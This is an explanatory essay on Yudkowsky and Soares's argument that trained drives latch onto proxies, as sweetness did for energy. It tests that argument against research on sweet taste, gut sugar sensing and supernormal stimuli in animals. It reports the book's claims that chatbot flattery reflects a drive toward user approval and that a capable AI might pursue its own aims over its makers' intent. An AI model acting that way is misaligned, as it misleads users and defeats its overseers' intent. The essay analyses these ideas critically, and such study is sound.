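# Superstimuli and sucralose: how learned preferences come apart from their training target

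## The argument from sucralose, and the terms it uses

Sucralose is an artificial compound that tastes intensely sweet but gives the body no energy. People like sweet things because, for most of human history, sweet food carried energy, and people who sought it out were more likely to survive and have children. Chemists later learned to supply the taste without the energy. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares treat this history as a model of what will happen with artificial intelligence. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California non-profit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, and Soares is its president.

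The example comes from the book's fourth chapter, "You Don't Get What You Train For", which Yudkowsky and Soares continue online in their *Resources for Chapter 4*. AI companies train their systems to be helpful and obedient. Yudkowsky and Soares expect these systems to behave that way in training, but to choose something quite different if they had enough power. In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), a review written the day the book came out, Robin Hanson quotes the sentence that applies the example to AI. It states that nobody knows how to stop an obedient young AI from one day "inventing its own sucralose version of subservience". That version would satisfy whatever had made the AI obey, without the AI obeying.

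The *training target* is whatever a process of selection or training actually rewards, such as reproduction in evolution or high ratings in chatbot training. A *drive* is an internal tendency to seek something. The term applies to squirrels, people and AI systems, and does not imply feeling. A *proxy* is a feature that correlated with the training target during training and that a drive responds to instead of the target. Sweetness is a proxy for energy, and so indirectly for reproduction. An agent's *option space* is the set of outcomes it can bring about. A forager's option space included honeycomb, and an industrial society's includes sucralose.

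In these terms the argument has six steps:

1. Training acts on behaviour. It strengthens whatever inner machinery produces the rewarded behaviour, and the machinery that is easiest to build usually responds to a simple proxy.
2. In the range of situations that came up during training, serving the proxy also serves the target.
3. As an agent becomes more capable, its option space grows, and some of the new options are off-distribution, that is, unlike anything met in training.
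4. In the larger option space, the outcome that satisfies the drive best lies far from the target.
5. AI training has the same structure, since it too rewards outward behaviour and leaves open which drives produce it.
6. A superintelligence, an AI much better than the best humans at nearly every mental task, could bring about the outcome it ranks highest, and that outcome would contain little that people value.

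The philosopher Joe Carlsmith reconstructs the reasoning similarly in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), but emphasizes its conclusion. The crucial phrase in his version is "what they most want". The argument concerns an agent's first choice among everything it could do, which may be nothing like the choices it makes when it has few options.

### Natural selection as a training process

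In the online supplement *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, Yudkowsky and Soares use the example of a squirrel to explain how a drive comes to target a proxy. Food is scarce in winter, and many ancestors of today's squirrels starved before they could mate in spring. Those with a slight instinct to hide nuts survived a little more often. Over many generations, this produced squirrels with an inborn compulsion to hoard. A squirrel hoards because it has this drive, without knowing that hoarding spreads its genes, and plausibly without even knowing that it provides food later.

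A squirrel could in principle have the single aim of passing on its genes, understand that winter is coming and that it must survive to mate, and store nuts as part of a plan. But it would need a brain that can handle concepts like "winter" and "mating" and the links between them, and its ancestors had to get through the winter long before any squirrel had such a brain. Random variation produced the instinct to store nuts first. That instinct is also fairly crude. According to the few studies that Yudkowsky and Soares mention, squirrels fail to recover more than 70 per cent of the nuts they hide, apparently because they forget where they put them. In similar studies, beavers plug holes when they hear running water but ignore a visible leak that experimenters have silenced.

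In Yudkowsky and Soares's account, human appetite has the same kind of origin. For people to want nutrition itself, natural selection would have had to find genes for the concept of nutrition, for knowledge of how a food's taste and smell relate to its nutritional value, and for a connection between that knowledge and the desire to eat. It was far easier to wire a few tastes into an existing reward system. Flavour correlated with nutrition, and nutrition correlated with reproduction, so they call human desires "proxies of proxies".

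The difference hardly showed in the ancestral environment, a point Soares emphasises in Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), an interview with the podcast's host, Spencer Greenberg. An observer of early humans would have seen them eating more or less what they needed and raising children. The observer could have concluded that humans care about reproduction, or that they care about other things that happen to lead to it and will invent birth control when they can. Both theories predict the same behaviour on the savannah, so the behaviour is no evidence for either. The observer might have suspected the difference after seeing people go to great lengths for honeycomb, but it became obvious only once humans were clever enough, as Soares puts it, to "make more options for themselves".

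In the supplement *Why would an AI steer toward anything other than what it was trained to…*, Yudkowsky and Soares also give examples from reproduction. Sperm and egg banks gave people the chance to have hundreds of offspring, but people did not rush to use them. The supplement also reports an informal online poll in which a "shady superbeing" offers, for one dollar, to have a million children born next year who each carry one of your chromosomes. In terms of natural selection this is an enormous bargain, which Yudkowsky and Soares calculate as equal to about 21,739 children. (A child inherits 23 chromosomes from each parent, so the true figure is about double.) Of more than 1,500 respondents, 48.9 per cent turned the offer down. Yudkowsky and Soares advise against taking the poll very seriously, since the respondents were mostly Yudkowsky's followers on Twitter and some may have distrusted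 the superbeing.

### How a language model is made

A language model takes in text and produces more text, using billions of numbers, called *weights*, that determine how an input turns into an output. An automated procedure sets these numbers, rather than an engineer. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) explains that the weights start out random and are then adjusted billions of times to make correct outputs more likely.

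The procedure is called *gradient descent*. For each batch of text, the computer works out how a slight change in each weight would have affected the error in the model's predictions. It then moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. In symbols, a weight *w* becomes *w* − η · ∂*L*/∂*w*, where *L* is the error on the batch and η is a small number that sets the step size. Boston University's course notes *NN I* compare this to looking for a valley in fog, with height standing for error. A walker who can see only the nearby ground finds the steepest way down, takes a few steps and looks again.

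During *pretraining*, the first stage, the error measures how badly the model predicts the next word in a vast amount of mostly human text. Much of a model's ability comes from this stage, because a model can't predict the next move in a written chess game very well without learning some chess. The pretrained model still only continues text. Developers turn it into an assistant in the later stages, together called *post-training*, which Greenberg lists in his conversation with Soares on Clearer Thinking. People write examples of good answers, and the model learns to imitate them. People also compare pairs of answers and mark the better one. Developers use these comparisons to train a second network, the *reward model*, to predict which answer a person would prefer, and its scores serve as rewards for the first network. Soares adds a newer kind of training, in which the model writes a long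 chain of reasoning on a problem, such as one in mathematics, and training reinforces the chains that end in a correct solution.

Developers reward outputs, and training adjusts the weights into some arrangement that produces them. No one writes a goal into the weights at any point in this sequence. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to evolution in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, writing that both processes blindly adjust something inside until the required behaviour comes out.

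Different internal drives can produce the same behaviour. Suppose a company trains a robot to paint a barn red. The robot might end up with a drive towards red barns, but Yudkowsky and Soares think it could just as easily acquire a drive towards smooth, regular arm movements, bright colours or approving looks from the owner. Most likely it would have a mixture. Any of these drives would get the barn painted, and they would lead to different behaviour only when the robot could do something other than paint barns. A chatbot's training data are similarly ambiguous, because an answer that helps the user and an answer that makes the user press "thumbs up" are usually the same answer. Yudkowsky and Soares read the flattery of recent chatbots as a sign that the chatbots have acquired a drive towards getting the thumbs-up.

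Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that natural selection and gradient descent differ. Natural selection has to encode everything in a genome of about 3 billion DNA bases, roughly 750 megabytes, which must then grow a whole brain. Gradient descent sets every weight directly and can absorb far more detail. They think this makes matters worse for AI. Our ancestors needed to look like good friends, but a handful of genes could not encode a complete guide to faking it, so it was simpler to build creatures that really were good friends. Gradient descent can encode an immense number of conversational patterns, which makes the simple solution much less necessary. So they expect AI systems to end up with proxies too, though different ones from ours.

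The last step of the argument depends on how large an option space can become. In an interview with Yascha Mounk, Soares defines superintelligence as AI that is "better than the best human at every mental task". Such an AI would have options that no person has thought of. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer points out that a human writer cannot give an example of an option no human could have dreamed of. He instead uses an analogy in which ants were somehow able to align humans with the interests of ants, and writes the memoirs of the humans who might have resulted.

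### From the candy bar to the book

Yudkowsky made the central comparison in a 2007 essay that was not about AI. *Superstimuli and the Collapse of Western Civilization* begins with people who died after playing online games for days without rest. To explain how a product could have such a hold on its users, Yudkowsky uses the idea of a *superstimulus* (or supernormal stimulus), an artificial or exaggerated stimulus that draws a stronger response than the natural stimulus the response evolved for. Biologists knew the effect from Niko Tinbergen's experiments on animals. Yudkowsky's example is a candy bar, which has more concentrated sugar, salt and fat than anything a hunter-gatherer could have eaten. He describes it as "a point in tastespace that wasn't in the training dataset".

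Although the phrase comes from machine learning, the danger in the essay comes from market competition. A firm that makes its game 5 per cent more addictive may take half its competitor's customers, so firms keep making their games more addictive well past the point of harm. The essay's consumers are tempted by things other people invent, whereas in the book a capable enough AI searches for whatever best suits its drives and makes it itself.

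Yudkowsky summarized the general principle in the title of a follow-up essay that November, "Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers". Chapter 4 opens with a parable about two aliens, Klurl and Trapaucius, who watch apes on the savannah and, according to the supplement *Human Values Are Contingent*, try to predict what those apes will become. In a related example that began as a tweet, Yudkowsky suggested that an alien who knew what evolution had selected for would expect modern people to crave bear fat with honey and salt flakes, and would not think of ice cream. (*And it was surprisingly good* describes making the dish.) Sucralose is a more extreme example than the candy bar, because a candy bar still provides energy, in fact too much of it, while sucralose provides the proxy, sweetness, without the energy it stood for.

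### What Yudkowsky and Soares do not claim

The argument doesn't require a malicious AI. Yudkowsky and Soares write that the extinction they fear "would be a side effect" of an AI pursuing something else. AI Frontiers reports that the book compares this to how people treat orangutans. Most people wish orangutans well, but people still destroy their forests because they want the land.

*Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder* grants that a sufficiently smart AI would fully understand what its creators had wanted it to want, but denies that it would therefore adopt those wishes. People today understand what natural selection rewarded in their ancestors, yet very few respond by devoting their lives to donating sperm. They reconsider their aims using the values they already have, and an AI with an odd aim would do the same. Its example is an AI that wants to bake cheesecakes 300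 metres tall. The AI could see that humans find this absurd, but it would also see, correctly, that continuing to want such cheesecakes would help get them made.

Yudkowsky and Soares are just as firm that human desires are no less valuable for having begun as proxies. They count love and friendship among the things most worth fighting for, though both are by-products of evolution selecting for something else. They point out that a child's growth is a chemical process, and that the child is no less wonderful for that. In their view, people have no duty to give up love to become better at spreading their genes. They fear that an AI would also end up with proxies, and would have no more reason to trade them for what its makers intended than we have to trade love for spreading our genes.

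## What a taste for sweetness responds to

An animal's liking for sugar depends partly on a receptor in the mouth, which sucralose activates much as sugar does, and partly on sensors in the gut, which respond differently to the two substances. In the argument from sucralose, sweetness is a single signal for energy, which simplifies the biology.

### The receptor on the tongue

Humans taste sugars and artificial sweeteners with the same receptor, a pair of proteins called T1R2 and T1R3 on the surface of taste bud cells. Each protein has a large outer part, called a Venus flytrap domain, made of two lobes with a cleft between them. When a suitable molecule settles in the cleft of T1R2, the lobes close on it, which changes the shape of the rest of the receptor.

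*Structure and activation mechanism of human sweet taste receptor* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses electron microscopy of frozen samples to compare the empty receptor with one holding sucralose. The receptor was a hybrid of human T1R2 and mouse T1R3, which responds to sweeteners much as the fully human receptor does. Sucralose folds into a U-shape in the cleft between T1R2's two lobes, and the angle between the lobes narrows from 112 to 103 degrees. A loop of T1R2 then pushes into the gap between the two proteins and forces their lower lobes apart, which appears critical for switching the receptor on. Because sucralose is a modified sugar, Wang and colleagues infer that natural sugars probably bind in a similar way. The match may not be perfect, since *Molecular Dynamics Insights into TAS1R2 Transmembrane Domain Activation* reports that sucralose binds only to T1R2, while natural sugars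 bind to both proteins.

A molecule doesn't have to resemble sugar to taste sweet. Advantame, a sweetener derived from aspartame, makes different contacts in the same cleft and closes it to the same angle. *Sweet and umami TAS1R receptors* lists binding sites elsewhere on the receptor, including one for brazzein, a sweet-tasting protein. The receptor responds to anything that moves it into its active shape, regardless of how much energy the molecule provides.

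The later steps don't measure energy either. According to *Sucralose*, a review of the sweetener's effects on health, the receptor sets off a chain of reactions that releases calcium inside the taste cell. The calcium opens a channel called TRPM5, sodium flows in, and the cell releases ATP, a chemical messenger that excites the nerve.

Sucralose is about 600 times as sweet as table sugar (sucrose) by weight. About 60 milligrams of it could replace the 35 grams of sugar in a can of cola, and 60 milligrams of anything provides almost no energy. The body gets practically no energy even from that amount, because sucralose is sucrose with three chlorine atoms in place of three hydroxyl groups (each an oxygen atom bonded to a hydrogen atom), and the enzymes that split sucrose can't split sucralose. Most of it passes through the gut unabsorbed, and the kidneys remove most of the rest unchanged.

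### The sensors in the gut

Mice prefer sugar to an equally sweet solution of sucralose, even when they can't taste the sugar, so taste alone can't explain the preference.

Mice without working TRPM5 channels cannot taste sweetness. In *Food reward in the absence of taste receptor signaling* (2008), de Araujo, Oliveira-Maia and colleagues at Duke University tested whether such mice could still learn to like sugar. Scitizen's *Food Reward in the Absence of Taste Receptor Signaling* (2008), a summary for general readers, describes the procedure. In daily 30-minute sessions, the mice had a sucrose solution on one side of the cage one day and plain water on the other side the next. They showed no preference at first but gradually drank more on the sucrose side. In a final test, both bottles held water, and the mice drank almost entirely from the side where the sucrose had been.

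The researchers then repeated the experiment with sucralose. Ordinary mice drank it eagerly, while sweet-blind mice ignored it and learned no preference. The researchers also measured dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in reward. Sucrose raised dopamine in both kinds of mice, but sucralose raised it only in ordinary mice.

*Hypothalamic melanin concentrating hormone neurons communicate the nutrient value of sugar* reports a similar experiment, in which sweet-blind mice received sucrose on one side and sucralose on the other, on alternate days. Two control groups later showed preferences of 70 and 79 per cent for the sucrose side. Mice without a particular group of neurons in the hypothalamus, a brain region that regulates appetite, showed a preference of 50 per cent, which is chance level.

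Calories can even outweigh taste. The Yale Daily News reported that in a later study de Araujo co-wrote, mice clearly preferred very bitter food with many calories to sweet food with few.

Tan, Sisti and colleagues (2020), in *The Gut-Brain Axis Mediates Sugar Preference*, looked for the path by which the gut affects the brain. They let nine mice choose freely between glucose and acesulfame K, another artificial sweetener, at concentrations that mice initially find about equally attractive. The mice drank from both bottles at first, but their preference shifted sharply within a day, and by 48 hours they were drinking almost only glucose. Sweet-blind mice made the same switch.

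Glucose in the intestine excited neurons of the vagus nerve, which connects the gut to the brainstem, and these excited a group of neurons in the brainstem. The sweetener had almost no effect on the glucose-sensitive vagal neurons. When Tan and colleagues silenced the brainstem neurons with a toxin, the mice still preferred either sweet solution to water but no longer learned to prefer glucose to the sweetener. So the attraction to a sweet taste and the learned preference for sugar depend on at least partly separate mechanisms.

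The gut, like the tongue, responds to a proxy for energy rather than to energy itself. The 2008 study concluded that its mice were responding solely to calories, but a comparison with sucralose can't establish that, because sucralose lacks both the calories and the sugar molecule. Tan and colleagues separated the two using MDG, a synthetic relative of glucose. A protein in the gut lining, SGLT-1, transports both glucose and MDG, but the body can't get energy from MDG. The mice still came to prefer MDG to the sweetener, as they had with glucose. They didn't develop a preference for fructose, which supplies energy but which SGLT-1 doesn't transport. The gut's signal therefore tracks a kind of molecule. This is a better proxy than sweetness, because natural foods that deliver glucose to the intestine also deliver energy, but MDG can trigger the signal without supplying energy, just as sucralose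 can taste sweet without supplying it.

Buchanan, Rupprecht and colleagues (2022), in *The preference for sugar over sweetener depends on a gut sensor cell*, found that neuropod cells start the signal. These cells are in the lining of the first part of the small intestine and connect directly to the vagus nerve. Both sugar and sucralose excite them, but sugar makes them release the messenger glutamate, while sucralose makes them release ATP. The researchers bred mice in which green light silences these cells, threaded a flexible optical fibre into the gut to deliver the light, and offered the mice sucrose and sucralose for an hour. With the light on, the eight mice had a sucrose preference of 58.9 per cent, against 90.8 per cent in control mice. The eight mice drank as much in total as before, and their preference for sucrose returned once the light was off.

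In four ordinary mice, drugs that blocked glutamate signalling in the gut similarly reduced the preference for sucrose, from 82.4 to 44.0 per cent. When Buchanan and colleagues instead used light to excite the neuropod cells of mice drinking sucralose, the mice drank more of it.

These groups of animals are small, and researchers still dispute how the signal reaches the brain. *Learning of food preferences*, a review, cites several studies in which animals learned to prefer flavours paired with glucose even after surgeons had cut the vagus nerve below the diaphragm. More recent work supports the vagal route. Yamada, Natsubori and colleagues (2025) found in *Immediate glucose signaling transmitted via the vagus nerve in gut–brain neural communication* that glucose in the gut activates the frontal cortex through SGLT-1, the vagus nerve and dopamine. The evidence that the gut distinguishes sugar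 from sweetener is much stronger than the evidence for any particular route to the brain.

### Sucralose and hunger in people

Nobody can run most of these experiments on humans. Buchanan and colleagues grew intestinal tissue from one human donor, and it released glutamate in response to sucrose but not sucralose. The other human evidence comes mainly from brain scans and questionnaires after a single drink.

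*Non-caloric sweetener effects on brain appetite regulation* (Chakravartti, Jann and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these trials. On three mornings, after a 12-hour fast, 75 adults aged 18 to 35 drank 300 millilitres of plain water, water with 75 grams of sucrose, or water with enough sucralose to taste equally sweet to them. The researchers measured blood flow in the hypothalamus, which they treat as a marker of hunger, and asked people how hungry they were.

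Blood flow in the lateral hypothalamus was higher after sucralose than after either sucrose or water. People also reported more hunger after sucralose than after sucrose. Chakravartti and colleagues had expected people to be hungrier after sucralose than after water too, but hunger did not differ between the two. This suggests that the 75 grams of sucrose, about 300 kilocalories, made people less hungry and that sucralose didn't.

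A more recent trial by Smeets, Veit and colleagues (2026), reported in *Brain and physiological responses to flavored waters with different sweeteners*, did not find the effect on the hypothalamus. Thirty healthy adults drank plain water and five sweet drinks on separate days, including one with 25 grams of sucrose and one with sucralose. No drink changed blood flow in the hypothalamus more than another. Hunger was about 5 points lower on a 100-point scale after sucralose than after water, and about 7 points lower after sucrose. The ingredients company Tate & Lyle made the drinks and employed one of the researchers. The smaller dose of sugar may also explain part of the disagreement, as Smeets and colleagues acknowledge.

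Their trial did show a difference in the ventral tegmental area, a midbrain region central to reward. Blood flow there was higher after sucralose than after sucrose at 30 minutes, but not at 5. A difference that appears so late probably reflects what happens after swallowing rather than taste.

An earlier study, *Impacts of Acute Sucralose and Glucose on Brain Activity during Food Decisions*, also provides some evidence against the idea that sucralose stimulates appetite. About 55 minutes after drinking sucralose, people showed less activity in brain regions that respond to food than they did after drinking water.

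None of these trials gave people both drinks for days to see whether they would come to prefer the one with sugar, as Tan and colleagues did with mice. *Do Nonnutritive Sweeteners Alter Appetite and Food Preferences in Children?*, a review from October 2026, warns that the rodent findings don't establish that the same mechanisms determine what children choose to eat. Full-sugar fizzy drinks outsell diet versions almost three to one, according to *Hypothalamic melanin concentrating hormone neurons communicate the nutrient value of sugar*, but this is suggestive at best, because habit and aftertaste could account for much of the difference.

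### What this does to the argument

The tongue's sweet receptor responds just as readily to a molecule that carries no energy, as Yudkowsky and Soares say. Beeler, McCutcheon and Cao (2012), in *Taste uncoupled from nutrition fails to sustain the reinforcing properties of food*, found that even without energy, taste makes animals prefer a food and eat more of it.

But the same study found that taste without nutrition is a much weaker reinforcer, so the example fits the argument less well. Animals also evolved a slower signal from the gut, which is closer to the target than taste is and adjusts what they seek according to what their food contained. An animal with both signals can find sucralose pleasant and still learn to choose sugar. Using sucralose to predict the behaviour of a trained system therefore requires knowing how many such signals the system has and how close each is to the target.

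A defender of the argument can reply that the extra signal makes the drive harder, but not impossible, to satisfy without the target. MDG already activates the gut sensor in mice, and light applied to neuropod cells produces the signal without any special molecule. Hwei-Ee Tan suggested in a news release from Columbia's Zuckerman Institute that the research might lead to sugar substitutes that "more closely mimic the way sugar acts on the brain". Such a substitute would satisfy both the tongue and the gut without providing energy. It would also be a better example for Yudkowsky and Soares than sucralose, because it would take more knowledge to make and would leave the animal with less reason to go back to sugar.

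People buy sucralose mainly because it lacks sugar's energy. Sugar is cheap and widely available, so they don't need a substitute to enjoy sweetness, and participants in the trial by Smeets and colleagues liked the sucralose drink about as much as the sucrose drink. Chakravartti and colleagues note that people often use such sweeteners when trying to lose weight. A person who picks the diet drink is satisfying an evolved taste while also pursuing a considered aim, and that aim explains why they chose sucralose over sugar. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge in a footnote to the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that knowledge of nutrition sometimes changes what people eat, even against their cravings.

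Whether the plan works is less clear. Francesco Branca, the World Health Organization's director for nutrition and food safety, says in ConfectioneryNews' *Do sweeteners increase appetite?* (2025) that replacing sugar with sweeteners doesn't help control weight in the long term. Chakravartti and colleagues report that studies that follow people over time link sweeteners to weight gain, while randomised trials find neutral or beneficial effects. People who are already gaining weight may be more likely to switch to sweeteners, which would explain some of the difference.

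### Exaggerated and decoupled stimuli

Sucralose and the candy bar, Yudkowsky's earlier example, illustrate different ways for a proxy to go wrong. Let *p*(*x*) be the strength of the proxy in an option *x*, and *t*(*x*) the amount of the target it delivers. An option is *exaggerated* if *p*(*x*) is above the highest value that occurred in training. It is *decoupled* if *t*(*x*) is far below the value that went with *p*(*x*) in training.

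A sweet food or drink can be exaggerated, decoupled from energy, both or neither. Ripe fruit is neither, and a candy bar is only exaggerated. A drink sweetened with sucralose is decoupled but usually not exaggerated. Sucralose is about 600 times as sweet as sugar by weight, but manufacturers use so little that the drink typically tastes about as sweet as the sugared version. Even the 75-gram sucrose drink that Chakravartti and colleagues matched with sucralose, which was more than twice as concentrated as cola, was far less sugary than honey. A sucralose syrup much sweeter than honey would be both exaggerated and decoupled.

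Whether a stimulus counts as decoupled also depends on which target we mean. The candy bar is only loosely coupled to reproduction, at least where food is plentiful and extra energy no longer helps people have children.

An agent that cares only about satisfying a drive will choose an exaggerated stimulus over the natural one, because it satisfies the drive better. A decoupled stimulus of ordinary strength only ties with the natural one, so the agent needs another reason to choose it, such as a lower price or a wish to lose weight. The argument about AI also requires that the option a drive ranks highest be decoupled from the target. Sucralose shows that people can make a decoupled option, but not that a drive for sweetness would rank it above sugar, and the mice that had two days to compare sugar with a sweetener eventually chose the sugar.

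## Animals that prefer an exaggerated copy

Biologists who study instinct have found animals that prefer an artificial stimulus to the natural one, which sucralose doesn't show. In the best-known case, Niko Tinbergen and his colleague Perdeck reported in 1950 that newly hatched herring gulls peck more at a thin red rod with white bands than at a model of a parent's head. Objects like the rod became known as supernormal stimuli.

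### Responses to a few features

The idea grew out of Tinbergen's earlier work on inborn responses. In *Social Releasers and the Experimental Method Required for Their Study* (1948), he argued that such a response depends on a few features of an object, which he called sign stimuli, and that the animal ignores other features even when it can see them. Male sticklebacks defending a territory attacked models with red undersides much more intensely than models without red, and the models' exact shape hardly mattered. The ornithologist David Lack found that robins attacked a bare tuft of red breast feathers but ignored a complete stuffed young robin with a brown breast.

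These animals accepted a crude copy, which is different from preferring an exaggerated one. Tinbergen also found that the effects of different features add up. Male grayling butterflies chase passing females, and they chase a model more often if it is dark, flutters and is close by. A pale, gliding model attracted few males, and painting it dark attracted about as many more as making it flutter. Tinbergen compared this to a reservoir that collects the effects of all the stimuli, so that the response depends only on their total.

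Suppose the strength of a response is roughly *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + …, where each *x* is the strength of one feature and each *w* is its weight. An object with one or two very strong features can then produce a stronger response than any natural object, even if it lacks the other features.

### Model eggs

Gulls and many other ground-nesting birds will try to incubate almost anything rounded, so eggs are easy to imitate. In herring gull tests that Tinbergen published with Booy in 1937, blue, yellow, black and white eggs worked equally well, but red was an exception. A gull with a red wooden egg in its nest would start to sit down, stop to peck at the egg, and start again. Tinbergen concluded that the shape triggered sitting and the red colour triggered pecking.

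Baerends and Drent (1982) put two model eggs on the rim of a herring gull's nest and recorded which one the gull rolled in first. The gulls tended to take the larger egg, even when it was bigger than a real one, and preferred speckled eggs to plain ones. Ringed plovers, whose eggs are light brown with darker spots, preferred white models with black spots. An oystercatcher tried to sit on a giant model egg while its own egg lay nearby. Ross-Smith's doctoral thesis, *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus* (2009), lists greylag geese and pied flycatchers among the other birds that respond this way to certain sizes or colours of egg.

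### The red rod

An adult herring gull has a red patch on its yellow bill. Chicks peck at the patch, and the parent regurgitates food. In 1937, Friedrich Goethe tested the patch with two stuffed heads, one with its patch painted yellow. Two chicks taken from a nest pecked 66 times at the head with the red patch and 26 times at the other.

Tinbergen and Perdeck showed newly hatched chicks a series of model heads, each slightly altered, and counted the pecks. Some alterations, such as a long, narrow bill, increased pecking above the normal level. The chicks pecked most at an object that looked nothing like a head, a red rod with three white rings near its pointed tip.

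Ross-Smith tested Tinbergen and Perdeck's result statistically, which they had not done, using a closely related species, the lesser black-backed gull, on an island in the Bristol Channel. She showed 31 incubator-hatched chicks, all less than two days old, two card models of an adult's head, one in profile and one seen from below, and a red rod 3 millimetres thick. In 30 seconds the chicks pecked an average of 21.7 times at the rod, 17.1 times at the profile and 16.2 times at the view from below, so the rod drew about 27 per cent more pecks than the profile.

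In another experiment, with 22 chicks, she added the rod's features to the head one at a time. The plain head drew 10.4 pecks and the rod 20.9. White stripes alone raised the head's score to 17.1. A red bill alone raised it to 13.9, but this increase was not statistically significant. Making the bill longer or thinner made almost no difference. The four increases sum to 10.95 pecks, close to the 10.5-peck difference between the rod and the plain head, as Tinbergen's principle of summation predicts.

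The size of the effect depended on what else the chicks saw. Ross-Smith also ran the test in reverse, with another 22 chicks and models that each had three of the rod's four features. This time the ordinary head drew 20.1 pecks and the rod 22.0, too small a difference to rule out chance. She suspects that seeing so many strong stimuli raised the chicks' pecking in general.

It isn't certain what the rod copies. Tinbergen and Perdeck suggested that a chick crouching in the nest first sees its parent's bill from below, where it looks narrow and the red patch looks long. If so, the model seen from below should have done better than the profile, but it didn't. Chicks of gull species whose adults have no red patch also respond strongly to such rods. Ross-Smith thinks the rod may resemble food, since young chicks eat reddish, segmented worms. An earlier study that she cites found that chicks call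 when they peck at model heads but are nearly silent when they peck at rods, as if they took the rods for something to eat. She could not rule out that the preference is an accident of the chicks' nervous system. If the rod does resemble a worm, it is more a stimulus for a different drive than an exaggerated bill, but counting pecks can't distinguish between these explanations.

### What Tinbergen's published figures left out

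Tinbergen's most famous gull experiment, from 1947, was about the colour of the patch on the gull's bill. When he moved to Oxford, he left the original data sheets in Leiden. They later reached Carel ten Cate, a biologist there, according to Machteld (2013), one of ten Cate's former doctoral students. Ten Cate compared the sheets with Tinbergen's publications and found that the published account had come to differ from the data.

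According to a *Nature* news report by John Whitfield, reproduced in Talpa's *The red spot*, Tinbergen showed chicks model heads with red, black, blue, white or yellow patches, and the chicks pecked more at black than at red. He had shown the red patch much more often than the others, and in 1949 he concluded that the chicks had grown used to it. In a smaller experiment that showed red and black equally often, chicks preferred red. Tinbergen used this result to calculate a correction, which he applied to the original figures. He was open about this at first, but his books of 1951 and 1953 presented the corrected figures as if they were the raw results.

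In *Tinbergen revisited* (2009), ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues repeated the 1947 experiment with replicas of the models. Red again failed to come first when they showed it more often than the other colours, and the chicks lost interest in it disproportionately. They then showed every model equally often, an experiment that Tinbergen had described but never carried out. Red came first, confirming a guess that Tinbergen had reported as a finding, and the order of the other models stayed the same.

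The correction affects the evidence for the natural preference for red patches. It doesn't affect the evidence about the rod, since Ross-Smith's results don't depend on Tinbergen's figures. But both sets of experiments show that a chick's ranking of stimuli can change with how often it has seen each one and what else it saw alongside.

### Beetles on bottles

In September 1981, in Dongara, Western Australia, the entomologists Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz saw male jewel beetles trying to mate with discarded beer bottles. They published the observation in 1983. The males fly a metre or two above the ground in search of the large, flightless females, according to Australian Geographic's *Australia's beer-loving jewel beetle*.

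The researchers also ran a small test, according to KUNC's *The love that dared not speak its name* (2013). They put four bottles on open ground, and two attracted beetles within half an hour. Six males mounted the bottles, and none left until the researchers removed it. One male stayed on a bottle while ants bit its genitals. According to WGBH's version of the same piece (2013), beer wasn't the attraction, because the bottles were dry and the males didn't gather at the open end. The bottles had a shiny brown surface with small bumps near the base, and reflected light much as a female's wing cases do.

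A bottle is far larger than a female beetle and cannot produce offspring, so it is both exaggerated and decoupled from reproduction. No later signal appears to have corrected the males, whereas mice that drank sweetener for two days had a signal from the gut to guide them back to sugar. Gwynne and Rentz put out only bottles, so their test shows that a bottle can attract and hold a male, but not whether he would choose it over a female.

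### Cuckoos and their hosts

Brood parasites such as the common cuckoo lay their eggs in other birds' nests, and the hosts raise the young. Biologists have often explained the hosts' devotion by calling the parasite's begging supernormal. Ross-Smith gives the cuckoo nestling, with its large, colourful gape and intense calls, as a natural example. She also cites contrary evidence from a 1999 study by Noble and colleagues, which found that the red gape was not a supernormal stimulus for three common host species.

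The evidence for the call is better. One cuckoo nestling sounds like a whole brood of reed warblers, which leads reed warbler parents to bring more food. The call is supernormal compared with that of a single chick, but reed warblers regularly hear a full brood, so it may not be outside the range in which their response evolved. In that case the call is decoupled rather than exaggerated, because the parents hear a familiar level of begging but the food they bring raises none of their own young.

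### Why selection can leave a response open-ended

Staddon's *A Note on the Evolutionary Significance of "Supernormal" Stimuli* (1975) offers an evolutionary explanation for such preferences. Natural selection can shape responses only to stimuli that animals encounter. Let *f*(*x*) be how often a stimulus of strength *x* occurs, and *c*(*x*) how much responding wrongly to it reduces reproductive success. The selection pressure on the response at *x* is then roughly *f*(*x*) · *c*(*x*). If a stimulus never occurs, *f*(*x*) is zero, so there is no selection pressure on the response, however harmful it would be.

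The pressure can also be lopsided. A bird that readily sits on very small objects may waste weeks on a pebble or a failed egg, so selection favours birds that prefer larger ones. No egg in the nest is ever twice the normal size, so selection has no occasion to add an upper limit. A simple rule, "the larger the better", works for every egg the bird will meet and goes wrong only when an experimenter brings a giant one. (Learning can produce a similar lopsidedness, known as peak shift.)

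The clearest sign of this is a preference for traits a species has never had. Ross-Smith cites least auklets, small seabirds whose females prefer males with artificial crests, although males of the species naturally have no crest. She also cites a frog whose females prefer calls with an extra ending that only males of a related species produce.

Selection acts against a preference for extreme stimuli once those stimuli become common enough and responding to them does enough harm. If oversized parasitic eggs became common in nests, birds that rejected them would leave more offspring. The same pressure limits parasites. In a 2001 model by Holen and colleagues, hosts keep accepting a parasite's signals only if those signals stay below a certain intensity. Endler and Basolo (1998), in *Sensory ecology, receiver biases and sexual selection*, also reject the view that such preferences are fixed,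 because nervous systems keep evolving as environments change. This evolution takes generations, so it could not keep up with the sudden arrival of beer bottles in the Australian bush.

Even where selection has not acted, a response may not keep rising as a feature is exaggerated. Ross-Smith tested rods from 1 to 12 millimetres thick on 54 chicks, and pecking peaked at 3 to 4.5 millimetres and declined for thinner and thicker rods. Large red patches on a model bill drew no more pecks than medium ones. Outside the familiar range, the response depends on how the animal's senses and nerves happen to work, so it may rise with one feature and level off or fall with another. Staddon's account explains why exaggerated preferences are possible, but predicting a particular one requires knowing the mechanism.

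### Deirdre Barrett's extension to people

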